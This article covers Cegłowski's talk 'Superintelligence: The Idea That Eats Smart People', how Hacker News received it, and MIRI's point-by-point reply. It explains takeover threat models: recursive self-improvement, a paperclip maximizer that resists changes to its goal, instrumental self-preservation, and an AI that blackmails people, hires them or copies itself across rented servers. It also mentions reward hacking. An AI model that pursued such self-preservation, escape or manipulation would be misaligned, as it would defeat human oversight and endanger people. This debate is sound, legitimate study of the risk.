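# Hacker News and Maciej Cegłowski's talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People"

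## The talk and the argument it attacks

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers in Croatia. In it he mocks the argument that a machine able to improve itself could soon escape human control and destroy humanity. He posted the text on his blog, Idle Words, and readers of Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site for programmers, discussed that version in December 2016.

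The subject was odd for the occasion because keynote speakers at such events usually promote a new tool or method, as the reviewer in Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…* (2017) remarked. The synopsis, which timboucher.ca reprints, described apocalyptic ideas about AI as a "cognitive hazard" that infects smart people in particular and leaves them useless for practical work. It presented the talk as an attempt to vaccinate the next generation of developers against these ideas.

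### Cegłowski and Hacker News

Cegłowski was born in Warsaw in 1975 and moved to the United States at six. In *This Guy Right Here*, he calls himself an "ex-painter and computer guy". After some years as an engineer at Yahoo and elsewhere, he founded Pinboard, a paid bookmarking site, in 2009. Beyond tellerrand's *Maciej Cegłowski*, a conference biography, describes him as its only employee and an outspoken advocate of small paid websites as an alternative to startup culture. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of talks, including the Zagreb talk, criticizing the technology industry and above all the surveillance that pays for free websites. He spoke as a programmer and a critic of his trade. He has never treated AI as unimportant. In an undated CV, he looks for work on its "social and civilizational consequences" and calls the technology transformative.

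On Hacker News, users submit links, other readers upvote the ones they like, and each submission collects a score in points and a thread of comments. Stories have no downvote button, according to the FAQ of Hacker News. The software ranks a story by dividing its points by a power of its age, and then flags from users, a filter against overheated discussions and the moderators' own decisions can move it up or down. The FAQ also tells users to vote for a story because they find it "intellectually interesting". A high score therefore shows that many readers thought a piece worth attention. It is weaker evidence that they agreed, because somebody who thinks a talk is wrong has no way to take a point off it and can only flag it or argue underneath. (They argued: the site's moderator, listing earlier discussions in thoughtpeddler's *Superintelligence* (2026), a later thread on the same talk, counted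 580 comments for December 2016.)

Y Combinator, a startup investor, owns and funds Hacker News. Its president in 2016 was Sam Altman, whose appointment its co-founder Graham (2014) announced in *Sam Altman for President*. Altman was also co-chairman of the AI company OpenAI, according to the short biography in Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016). Cegłowski criticises Altman by name in the talk, so the talk reached its largest audience on a site owned by the company Altman ran. This matters less than it might because Altman (2015), in *Two HN Announcements*, had already made Hacker News an autonomous unit with editorial independence, although its head moderator still reported to him. The FAQ also promises less moderation when Y Combinator is the topic.

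### Six premises and a runaway reaction

Cegłowski attacks an argument from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014, according to the review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), though Cegłowski says in the talk that it came out "last year". Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he argues that people would find it very hard to control. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Altman wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Cegłowski says he takes the scenario seriously enough to answer because the book has such powerful admirers.

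He begins with the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei, forced together hard enough, can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts, and the worry was that the heat would keep the reaction going through all the air on Earth. The physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved fairly well. Bostrom's scenario is a runaway reaction too, with intelligence in place of heat, and Cegłowski sets out six premises that it needs:

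1. Thinking minds exist, so a thinking mind is possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, piece of matter. With enough knowledge and the right technology, engineers could copy its structure and reproduce its behaviour in electronics. Cegłowski mentions two kinds of dissenter: people who believe that a brain needs a soul, and those who, like the physicist Roger Penrose, suspect that something extra happens at the quantum level.
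3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and evolution on Earth has reached only some of them. Before industry, a cheetah might have looked like the limit of speed. A motorcycle is faster, but evolution could get to motorcycles only by producing people first.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. The premise concerns physical limits, so it survives even if chip makers slow down for economic reasons.
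5. An AI would work on the time scale of electronics, in microseconds where a brain takes hours. It could also redesign itself and move into the new version without going through school again.
6. Whatever goals it had, an AI would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski hardly disputes the first four, which are claims about what is possible in principle. The explosion comes from the last two. Human engineers improve an AI until it is about as good as they are at most things, including designing AI. It then builds a slightly better version of itself, which is slightly better at building the next, and the cycle runs at machine speed until it meets some natural limit, perhaps far above any human. This is called recursive self-improvement, and a very quick passage from human level to superintelligence is called a hard takeoff. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003)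 wrote that this passage might be "a matter of days rather than years", because reaching human level looks much harder than going on from there.

The six premises do not establish whether a mind gets smarter faster than the work of improving it gets harder. Premise 5 concerns how fast the mind runs, and premise 6 gives it a motive to improve itself. Suppose the first redesign takes a month. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … months, which never passes two, however many rounds there are. If the easy improvements come first and each round takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. Several of Cegłowski's later objections target this gap.

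Cegłowski jokes about the sixth premise, calling it the most "unabashedly American" of the set and illustrating it with a picture of the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) supports a similar premise without appealing to ambition. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will probably pursue them. One example is staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can do little to advance its goals. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. A machine built only to prove theorems would have a reason to become smarter, because it would then prove more of them.

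To show the premises at work, Cegłowski imagines a team that builds a robot to say funny things. Every day they redesign the software, compile it and listen to a joke. The first jokes are feeble, such as "What's grey and can't swim? A castle." As the robot gets funnier it also gets smarter, and its instincts about comedy become good enough that the designers take its advice on how to rebuild it. While they are home for the weekend, the robot repeatedly recompiles itself as fast as the hardware permits, improving the part of itself that is good at optimizing. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than anyone who ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing, as does everybody else who tries to talk to it. A few people manage to send it messages begging it to stop. It replies that it doesn't care whether people live, because its goal is just to be funny,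 and the reply is so witty that it kills them. With humanity gone, it builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse.

Cegłowski says this is a caricature, meant to immunise his listeners, but it is fairly faithful to the argument. The robot never breaks down or turns against its makers, and its goal on Monday is the one they gave it. Nobody had told it to leave the audience alive, but on Friday that made no difference because no joke it could tell was dangerous. The weekend is harder to believe, because Cegłowski doesn't explain how skill at jokes turns into skill at redesigning software. This is the same gap as before, and the comedy makes it easier to notice.

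### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

The robot is a comic version of a much better known example, the paperclip maximizer. In Cegłowski's version, a computer that runs a paperclip factory becomes sentient, improves itself to godlike power and sets about filling the universe with paperclips. It kills everyone for the iron in their blood, not out of malice. In Bostrom's 2003 version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. Bostrom adds that such a machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. He doesn't mention blood, and his machine need not be conscious, since he leaves open whether an artificial intellect would have any conscious life. Some of Cegłowski's best jokes, by contrast, depend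 on a machine that becomes conscious and then, like a person, finds its job depressing.

Both versions rest on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from his picture of intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a being could have plenty of it and still care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very stupid system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, and says that it does not show how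 easily anyone could give a superintelligence a particular goal. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and says that simple goals like paperclips would be easier to build in than human-like values. Cegłowski summarizes the thesis as "even very complex beings can have simple motivations", and rejects it.

If the thesis holds, decent values will not arise automatically with intelligence, so somebody has to put them there. Cegłowski compares an untuned AI to a plant on an alien planet, which would probably be poisonous by default. On the view he is describing, the only solution is a "moral fixed point", a set of values that stays the same through thousands of rounds of self-redesign. As an example, he reads out a description of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.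 The term means, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Cegłowski responds by telling his audience of programmers to go and write the code. He compares the whole project to the early twentieth-century attempt to put mathematics on a strict logical foundation, which he thinks ended in disaster.

### The visitors in robes

Before he argues against any of this, Cegłowski explains why he distrusts his own reaction to it. When he lived in Vermont in his twenties, he used to listen to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, while driving home from the airport through dark forest. Some nights he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. AI scenarios give him the same feeling. He found the right response described in an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who called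 it "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander had noticed that every crank history he read convinced him completely, and so did every rebuttal. The histories contradicted one another, so feeling convinced was a poor guide to which was true.

Cegłowski then asks his listeners to imagine people in funny robes at the front door, who say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity must prepare. Taking the inside view means judging a claim on the merits of its arguments, so a listener would ask how the visitors know about the UFO and why it is coming. Suppose they answer every question, and after an hour the case seems ironclad. The outside view means judging a claim by the record of similar claims and by the people and setting it comes from. These visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Anyone with some experience of the world will conclude that they are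 a cult, even without being able to find the flaw in their argument.

The plan of the talk follows from the story. Cegłowski first takes the inside view and argues that the case for superintelligence is "somewhat silly" and full of unwarranted assumptions. His examples include Stephen Hawking's cat and the Australian army's failed war on emus. He then takes the outside view, saying that even listeners who still find the case persuasive should hesitate because there is something unpleasant about the culture around it, which he compares to a religion. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the most detailed of the replies, lists eleven arguments of each kind. If the inside arguments succeed, the scenario is unlikely, but the outside arguments are meant to make listeners doubt their own judgement of a clever argument, so they could succeed completely without making the scenario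 any less likely.

### Alchemists and drains

Near the end, Cegłowski gives his own view that people today understand the mind about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood matter. He credits the alchemists with being diligent experimenters who kept lab notebooks, asked good questions and were right that matter consists of tiny particles that recombine. But their instruments were not precise enough to show that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients, because some of the products escape as gas. They also followed false clues. Mercury fascinated them because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature, but it is not very interesting chemically, and it poisoned their brains. Students of the mind also have clues, including consciousness, sleep and dreams, the way children develop, and programs that process images somewhat as the brain does, but nobody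 yet knows which of them are misleading.

The comparison is a reason to be cautious about any confident account of what a superintelligence would do, including Bostrom's, but it is less reassuring about the danger. Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who would look up the philosopher's stone, the alchemists' means of turning base metals into gold, and find that it exists. But the gold is radioactive, and the same physics yields a new metal, two handfuls of which can destroy a city. So in Cegłowski's own story, the alchemists had many false clues but were right that the transformation was possible, and it proved more dangerous than any of them had imagined.

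In the meantime, Cegłowski worries about "AI as it actually exists". The systems of 2016 worked because companies fed them enormous amounts of data, and anyone who thinks this is the road to true AI has a reason to collect still more. He points to the microphones that technology firms were about to put into people's homes. For him, the pressing questions are how people can use machine learning to exploit others, how careless engineers build immoral behaviour into automated systems, and who gains power from all this. He argues that the industry has created a powerful system of social control, and that the people who run it are busy with a fantasy. MIRI treats this as his primary concern and the cultish look of the movement as his secondary one. It replies that attention to one kind of danger will probably draw attention to the other, and that work on the long-term problem, which is harder,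 needs to start earlier.

Cegłowski argues that more immediate problems should come first. He cites a saying about people who contemplate the infinite "instead of fixing the drains" and so die of cholera. He also compares worrying about superintelligence now to the atomic bomb scientists thinking only about whether they would ignite the atmosphere and forgetting that they were also making nuclear weapons. The real physicists checked the ignition risk and built the weapons, and Cegłowski had called that risk "a legitimate concern" at the start of the talk.

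## How Hacker News received the talk and used it later

Readers have submitted the talk to Hacker News at least six times in ten years. When the user thoughtpeddler posted it on 1 June 2026, the site's moderator, dang, replied with a list of four earlier submissions, headed "Related. Others?" Another reader's list includes a further submission from 2023. The moderator's list gives only comment counts, so points are harder to recover.

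| Thread | Comments | Points |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016, first submission | 4 | unknown |
| December 2016, main thread | 580 | more than 800 |
| November 2018 | 248 | unknown |
| January 2023 | 1 | unknown |
| June 2026 | about 160 in seven and a half hours | 114 after six hours |

The first two rows show submissions of the same talk in the same month. One drew four comments and the other drew 580, so the size of a thread depends a good deal on luck. A story needs a few early votes to stay on the front page long enough to collect more.

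thoughtpeddler offered another explanation for the timing. He suspected that the 2018 thread owed something to BERT, a language model that Google had published around then, and thought that January 2023 needed no explanation, presumably because ChatGPT was two months old. But the January 2023 submission got a single comment, at a time when AI was in the news every day. News about AI may prompt somebody to post the talk again, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will discuss it.

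### More than 800 points and a critical thread

The main thread, from December 2016, is the best evidence of how Hacker News received the talk, but that evidence is mixed. The thread got more than 800 points, which suggests that many readers liked the talk. That figure comes from a commenter on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, which studies reasoning errors and has long taken AI risk seriously. Another commenter there looked at the discussion and found it "mostly critical". That description is second-hand, and its author was not neutral, since the talk makes fun of LessWrong users. There is no comparable description from the talk's supporters.

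Both reports can be true. Submissions can't be downvoted, so a score of more than 800 points means that more than 800 accounts voted for the talk. The 580 comments probably came from far fewer than 580 people, because people in an argument often comment more than once. (One user wrote seven comments in the first hours of the 2026 thread.) Even if every comment had come from a different person who had also voted for the talk, at least 220 voters would have written nothing, so the comments don't show what those voters thought.

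There is also a reason to expect critics to write more. An upvote takes one click, whether the reader agreed, laughed or wanted to see an argument. People who disagree with a 45-minute talk have more to say about it than people who agree. The 2026 thread has examples of both. A commenter named stared approved of the talk in one sentence and then discussed his own ideas about intelligence. Another, socalgal2, went through it heading by heading, rejecting nearly every argument, before giving up and calling it a waste of time. The incentive to write was the same ten years earlier, though these comments aren't evidence of what people wrote then.

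So "approval" is too vague a word for the talk's reception in 2016. The talk was popular in that many people wanted others to see it. If the LessWrong commenter read the thread correctly, most of the people who commented were not persuaded. The votes and comments don't show how many readers agreed with Cegłowski.

### Praise from other sites

The talk also drew attention outside Hacker News in late December, almost two months after Cegłowski gave it in Zagreb. MetaFilter, a community site where members post and discuss links, had a thread on it on 22 December 2016. The technology publisher O'Reilly praised it. Boing Boing (2016), a widely read group blog, recommended it on 23 December in a post by a science fiction writer who had used superintelligent machines in his own stories. He agreed completely with Cegłowski, calling the fear of such machines "fundamentally evidence-free" and a potentially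 harmful belief system.

This praise is warmer than the reception the LessWrong commenter described on Hacker News, but the two are different kinds of evidence. A blogger usually recommends things he likes and can ignore a talk he thinks is bad. An open thread also draws comments from people who disliked the talk but wouldn't have blogged about it. So a glowing post on Boing Boing and a hostile thread on Hacker News would be unsurprising even if the two sites' readers had the same mix of views.

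MIRI, which the talk criticised, published a reply by Matthew Gray on 13 January 2017, about three weeks after the Boing Boing post.

### The thread of June 2026

The 2026 thread received about 160 comments in its first seven and a half hours, from 17:43 GMT on 1 June to 01:08 the next morning. Most contain no judgment of the talk. Cegłowski had used a cheetah to illustrate the limits of evolution, and about 25 comments grew out of one reader's remark that cheetahs have never been known to kill an adult human. That discussion soon turned to whether a person can outrun a horse. Another 20 or so comments are about the video game SOMA, in which an AI keeps humanity alive by horrible means. If the 2016 thread went off topic as often, only a small part of its 580 comments may have been about whether Cegłowski was right.

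A hand count of the verdicts is possible if the rule is strict. It includes a comment only if it judges the talk as a whole, and leaves out comments that praise or attack one passage, comments about AI in general, and four comments that the site had hidden. Six qualify, one for the talk and five against:

- **For:** stared, who likes the essay and has "very often referred to it" in conversations about human-level AI.
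- **Against:** socalgal2, who called it "a pretty bad talk"; smaudet, who called it terribly written and said it made no point; silexia, who found none of the arguments persuasive and recommended Bostrom's book instead; famouswaffles, who admired the opening and then met "one bad argument after another"; and holmesworcester.

The last of these, holmesworcester, is a debatable case. He considered the talk one of the rare critiques that understand the argument they attack and present it well. He then listed eight of Cegłowski's reasons for doubt and answered each one, so he belongs with the critics, though he was more generous than the other four.

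Under a looser counting rule, critics would still outnumber admirers, but by less. The commenter jjulius quoted Cegłowski's warning that Altman's political manoeuvres would provoke a backlash, and added "How right the author was." Another commenter agreed with his call for better science fiction, and a third said they had laughed at one of the jokes. Among the critics, emtel thought the argument about Einstein's cat "hilariously bad", and cjcole objected that the talk treats everybody who worries about AI as a believer in Bostrom's scenario. Later on 2 June, after the period of the count, another reader wrote that the main point still stood.

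Only one of the six verdicts favoured the talk, so one more comment on that side would double the number. The count agrees with what the LessWrong commenter reported about 2016, but it is weak support for that report, because the readers of 2026 had seen ten more years of AI. Several of them were arguing about who had turned out to be right. Animats wrote that the actual problems had been things like flattery, made-up answers and square miles of data centers, and that nobody had predicted them. reducesuffering wrote that events had vindicated the people who worried about superintelligence, and zarzavat wrote that AI had proved both easier to build and easier to align with human wishes than people had expected. socalgal2 complained, among other things, that the section on actual AI had not aged well.

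The user Jach, who had commented in the thread, also submitted MIRI's 2017 reply as a separate story. A copy from 2 June shows it with no comments and only the one point that every submission starts with. The same happens to most submissions, including one of Cegłowski's talk in January 2023, so this is poor evidence that readers preferred the talk to the rebuttal. But many people who saw the talk on the site that day probably didn't see MIRI's detailed reply.

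### Did the talk become a template?

Later sceptics of superintelligence on Hacker News sound like Cegłowski, but this alone doesn't show that they learned their scepticism from his talk. Linking to the talk as an answer and borrowing its phrases are signs of influence, but a commenter who only makes similar arguments could have reached them by reading Bostrom's book sceptically.

The clearest evidence that Hacker News users linked to the talk as a stock answer is a comment by stared, who describes it as a text to share whenever a certain subject comes up. But he is describing only his own habit, and he doesn't say how often he did this on Hacker News. The repeated submissions show that readers kept finding the talk worth posting, but this is weaker evidence that they used it to answer other people. dang's list is of little help because it covers stories, and a stock answer would normally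 appear as a link in a comment on another story.

There is better evidence on personal blogs, several of them about the web and its trade:

- In February 2021, Roblog linked to the text with the remark that its author had dug it out and re-read it "over and over again" since 2016.
- Jim Nielsen, in April 2022, quoted the passage on microphones and data collection, and also Cegłowski's line that AI risk is like string theory for programmers.
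- In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". The next day Global Nerdy's *Maciej Ceglowski's reassuring arguments…* offered the talk as a reason to think that the fuss might be for nothing.
- A few days later, Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, linked to it with the comment "From 2016. Still accurate".

Global Nerdy's post is the best example in this record of someone using the talk as a template. OpenAI made a new claim about superintelligence, and the blogger answered it with a text more than six years old. The four blogs also show that people took different things from the talk. Nielsen quoted the part about surveillance and Bjarnason the part about religion, and a reader could accept either part while thinking Cegłowski was wrong about what a superintelligent machine could do.

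Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought the talk back to a larger audience on 2 June, the day after thoughtpeddler's submission. The timing suggests the Hacker News thread may have prompted the post, though it could be a coincidence. The post also quotes the string theory line.

Phrases from the talk are useful evidence of its influence only when Cegłowski coined them. The comparison with string theory and the title are both distinctive, so if either appeared unexplained in a later thread, it would be a good sign that the writer knew the talk. "Nerd Apocalypse" is less useful because Cegłowski says in the talk that other people had already used it for belief in the singularity, the start of runaway machine intelligence. General comparisons with religion are also weak evidence. One appeared in the Hacker News thread *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, about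 the anniversary of Bostrom's book, but whoever made it could have thought of it without Cegłowski.

The main evidence against the template claim is that the scepticism predates the talk. Hacker News users were doubting a hard takeoff in a thread from 2010, six years before the talk and four before Bostrom's book. HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Superintelligence*, a page that gathers comments mentioning the book, contains further examples. One commenter, writing no later than January 2016 judging by the order of the page, was already complaining of a "flurry" of articles in which AI researchers tried to calm fears of superintelligence by pointing out how stupid current systems were. He thought the articles were correct about current systems but beside the point.

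Another exchange on the page dates from early 2016, shortly before the program AlphaGo won a famous victory at the board game Go. Cegłowski hadn't yet given his talk, so the commenters couldn't have been drawing on it. One programmer argued that software would eventually automate programming too, and that an intelligence explosion was therefore a sensible idea. Another replied that it wasn't happening any time soon. A third said that programming was much less well defined than Go.

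A second collection from HN Books shows why a comment's resemblance to the talk is poor evidence of the talk's influence. One reader, who gave up on Bostrom's book after about four chapters, dismisses it as a thought experiment and then criticizes the people around MIRI, whose beliefs and conduct he thinks should put donors off. Another commenter remarks that a poorly understood but potentially very bad risk could equally be an alien invasion. Cegłowski's talk has a similar combination of arguments against the idea, suspicion of the people who hold it, and mention of aliens. But the exchange is undated and nobody in it mentions him, so we can't tell from the wording alone whether the commenters were echoing the talk or had the same reaction before it.

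On this evidence, the template claim is too strong for Hacker News. The site already had sceptics making most of the same arguments before October 2016, and the user stared is the only one in the record who describes regularly using the talk as an answer. Cegłowski may still have made the scepticism more popular or given it better jokes. The way to find out would be to count the links to the talk in comments on other stories each year, including links posted to disagree with it.

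## The arguments about what an intelligent machine could do

When Cegłowski takes the inside view, he gives eleven reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would endanger humanity. Matthew Gray answers all eleven in order in his reply for MIRI. He thinks Cegłowski lays out Bostrom's case well, apart from some minor points. He ends by listing five of his own beliefs and says that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to the talk. Two of them are that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence, and that self-improvement can feed on itself with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". The list helps identify which objections would change the argument if they were right.

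### Cats, tigers and emus

After the six premises, Cegłowski adds the step from a very intelligent machine to a very powerful one. He describes a machine that understands people well enough to talk them into giving it factories and an internet connection. Four of his objections concern this step.

Cegłowski begins by complaining, in the Idle Words text, that "intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or the ability to make correct predictions, depending on the context. He is especially suspicious of treating it like processor speed, as if any smart enough mind could imitate a less intelligent one, however different their design. Without a definition, he argues, nobody knows whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximized. He suggests that the human level may be a trade-off, and that a much cleverer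 mind might sink into despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

Gray replies that vague terms are harmless unless an argument uses one word in two senses, and he knows of no place where Bostrom does that. He also argues that some abilities are general enough to be useful far beyond the problems that shaped them. Humans didn't evolve to do marine engineering, yet whatever makes them better than mice at building submarines also makes them better at building particle accelerators and developing drugs. Gray's example can't show whether the same abilities keep rising together above the human level.

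In the June 2026 thread about the Idle Words talk, socalgal2 avoided the problem of defining intelligence by arguing that a machine needs no more than human intelligence if it can copy itself, knowledge included, and pass thoughts to its copies perfectly. A thousand tireless copies of a good engineer would be formidable even if no mind could be smarter than a person. Cegłowski's doubts about definitions therefore weaken the claim that intelligence can rise a very long way, but a machine could be dangerous even if it can't.

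Cegłowski next argues that Stephen Hawking could have spent his whole career studying feline motivation and still not have talked his cat into its carrier. He thinks the example of a disabled man is fair because an AI would also start without a working body, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk people into things. For a stronger version, he replaces Hawking with Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but Cegłowski says that would be brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might put up a good fight.

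emtel pointed out that cat owners do get their cats into carriers, almost entirely because they are smarter than the cats. Even a tiger will end up in one if somebody drugs its food and waits. ethin answered that this missed the point, because every method emtel had mentioned was brute force. emtel asked how drugging an animal's food could count as brute force, and what wouldn't. fragmede suggested learning to speak cat and reasoning with the animal until it got in of its own accord.

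On that definition, ethin and fragmede are right that intelligence doesn't guarantee persuasion. But Cegłowski wants to show that an AI might struggle to make people do what it wants, and this isn't enough to show that, because people can drug a tiger and crate it without persuading it. Choosing the drug also takes knowledge that no tiger has. Training is another option besides force and conversation. suzzer99 noted that zookeepers spend months training a tiger to walk into the carrier for food, then shut the door behind it on the day of the move. Gray had suggested much the same for the house cat.

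Gray also denies that lacking a body would matter much. With an internet connection, a program can trade shares, hire freelancers, make phone calls, rent computers and copy itself onto them. It could pay somebody to put a cat in a carrier. He adds that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas, so somebody who can only send them text can still persuade, hire or blackmail them. The cat arguments still support a narrower warning that a mind very unlike ours might be bad at predicting us, and that intelligence may not achieve much without tools or time. The zookeeper, for example, has a tranquillizer only because other people invented and manufactured it.

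Cegłowski jokingly cites Australia's attempt to massacre emus on behalf of struggling farmers in the 1930s. As he tells it, the country sent motorized troops with truck-mounted machine guns, and the birds scattered into the landscape and won. The 1932 campaign in Western Australia did fail, but the government hardly tried. The army supplied only an officer, two soldiers and two machine guns. holmesworcester argued that Australia could probably kill every emu if it mattered enough, and added that people wipe out species by accident when they take something those species need to live. Those accidental extinctions are a closer parallel to the paperclip maximizer than the emu campaign is.

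Gray answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists can also release male mosquitoes with a gene that makes them father only sons, who carry the gene and father only sons in turn, until too few females remain. But there are still plenty of rats. Gray has good evidence that the more intelligent side gains ground over time, but much less evidence that it does so quickly. Bostrom's scenario is alarming largely because people would have no time to respond.

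### The robot that passes the butter

Cegłowski argues that a powerful machine might not want anything dangerous. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He gives the example of a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that an inventor builds to fetch butter. When the robot asks what its purpose is and hears the answer, it stares at its hands in despair. Cegłowski says a paperclip maximizer would very likely spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them on Reddit.

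Cegłowski uses his roommate to argue that an intelligent machine might lack ambition. The roommate was the smartest person Cegłowski had ever met, and all he did was lie around, smoke marijuana and play the video game World of Warcraft. Cegłowski suggests that an AI might use its superhuman powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

Gray agrees that a highly intelligent system probably needs a complicated understanding of the world, but he sees no reason why its goal must be complicated too. A company that tries to maximize its net present value, roughly what its future profits are worth today, has a simple goal but very elaborate plans. He then imagines an agent that chooses between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory by how many paperclips it expects from each. It will build the factory, however eloquently a human argues for poetry. This is correct almost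 by definition, since Gray has described an agent that counts nothing except paperclips, and it leaves open the harder question of whether anybody would build one.

In his answer to the roommate example, he concedes that humans aren't maximizers and finds this encouraging, because it suggests that engineers could design AI systems to pursue limited tasks. But he doesn't expect them to do so by default. It is easier to specify "as much as possible" in mathematics than to specify laziness, and companies make money from systems that solve more problems faster, not from a perfect World of Warcraft player. His view has further support, since a developer whose AI lay around all day would change its training until it worked, which nobody could do to the roommate.

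The example of the idle roommate refutes premise 6 as Cegłowski words it, that an AI would want to improve itself whatever its goals were. But Gray points out that Bostrom claimed only that self-improvement is useful for many goals, and one idle genius doesn't disprove that. As holmesworcester remarked, other clever people have overthrown the Czar and landed rockets.

The AI of 2026 doesn't look much like either the paperclip maximizer or the roommate. dan-robertson wrote that language models are generally good at working out what people mean and often bad at carrying it out, which is roughly the opposite of a genie that takes every wish literally. The nearest thing to the genie is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. These models did not arrive with one crude goal that they follow to the letter, which gives Cegłowski's argument some support.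 But Gray's warning that complex goals need not be humane still applies.

A debate between Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, and a guest called Lumpenspace illustrates the difference. Lumpenspace objected to the paperclip scenario because "it's boring", an objection close to Cegłowski's. Yet when Shapira asked whether the arc of intelligence bends toward morality, Lumpenspace said no. A mind that found paperclips boring might want something more interesting that was just as bad for people.

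### How fast could a machine improve itself?

Even an ambitious machine would set off an intelligence explosion only if it could keep improving itself quickly. Cegłowski doubts that it could, partly because AI's success in 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not from algorithms rewriting themselves. A trained network is also opaque, and he saw no way to tweak one to make it better, short of retraining it on more data. Similarly, he says he can't find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, he argues, and artificial minds may be too.

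Gray's reply about the AI of 2016 is the weakest of the eleven. He grants that Cegłowski may be right, adds that he may not be, and argues that safety research should start early anyway. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't answer the objection. His reply to the brain surgery argument is better. An AI might discover that it can replace multiplications with bit shifts, which move binary digits sideways and take less computation. It could install the change, restart and run faster without knowing which part of itself is good at what. It could also find more hardware, or improve its learning algorithm and then learn every new subject faster.

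Commenters were still arguing about recursive self-improvement in 2026. d_silin compared it to perpetual motion and asked how anybody could keep improving matrix multiplication, the arithmetic underneath machine learning. crlang44 answered that progress has come from the layers above the arithmetic, such as new network designs and training methods, and that an AI could try out new combinations of those. holmesworcester responded to the worry about data by saying that AI can now produce training data itself. tim333 gave the example of AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games of Go. Its makers later built MuZero, which became better than humans at chess, Go and shogi purely by playing against itself. Games suit this method because a program can always determine who won.

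Cegłowski's argument from childhood is that intelligent creatures start out helpless and cleverer species take longer to grow up, so people might have to spend decades raising an AI. It would have to learn from experience of the world and from people, and a faster processor would not speed up events in the world, which take seconds or longer.

Gray replies that a machine could learn from many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has seen 100,000. By his estimate, Britain's National Health Service deals with that many people in 3.6 hours, so one year of its data would contain about 50,000 years of medical experience. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need decades to mature. But learning from many patients at once doesn't make any of them recover faster, so if a new treatment takes five years to fail, the machine must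 still wait five years to find out.

His other example is AlphaGo. He wrongly guesses that at two years old it had played about as many training games as its human opponent, Lee Sedol, had at 33. It had played tens of millions of games against itself, far more than anybody could play in a lifetime. A computer can practise that much so quickly when it can simulate the activity, and Go is unusually easy to simulate.

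Cegłowski argues that intelligence belongs to a whole civilization more than to any one mind. His example is the American sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor can make a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. Gray thinks this is backwards. He asks readers to imagine an Einstein on every blade of a server rack instead of one colossal Einstein, all sharing each new insight and starting from everything humanity already knows. holmesworcester added that human brains started out on the savannah and eventually launched rockets. But that took a very long time, and Gray's Einsteins would run on chips that a worldwide industry has to make.

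Hardware is the main problem with a hard takeoff, according to tim333. If somebody told a coding AI to make a hundred improved versions of itself, train and test them, and have the best three repeat the process, it would use up all the available computing power, which human researchers could probably have used better. If each training run occupied all of a laboratory's computers for a month, the first hundred versions would take more than eight years, however quickly the AI could think. Small trial runs would shorten this a great deal, but every experiment would still use computer time.

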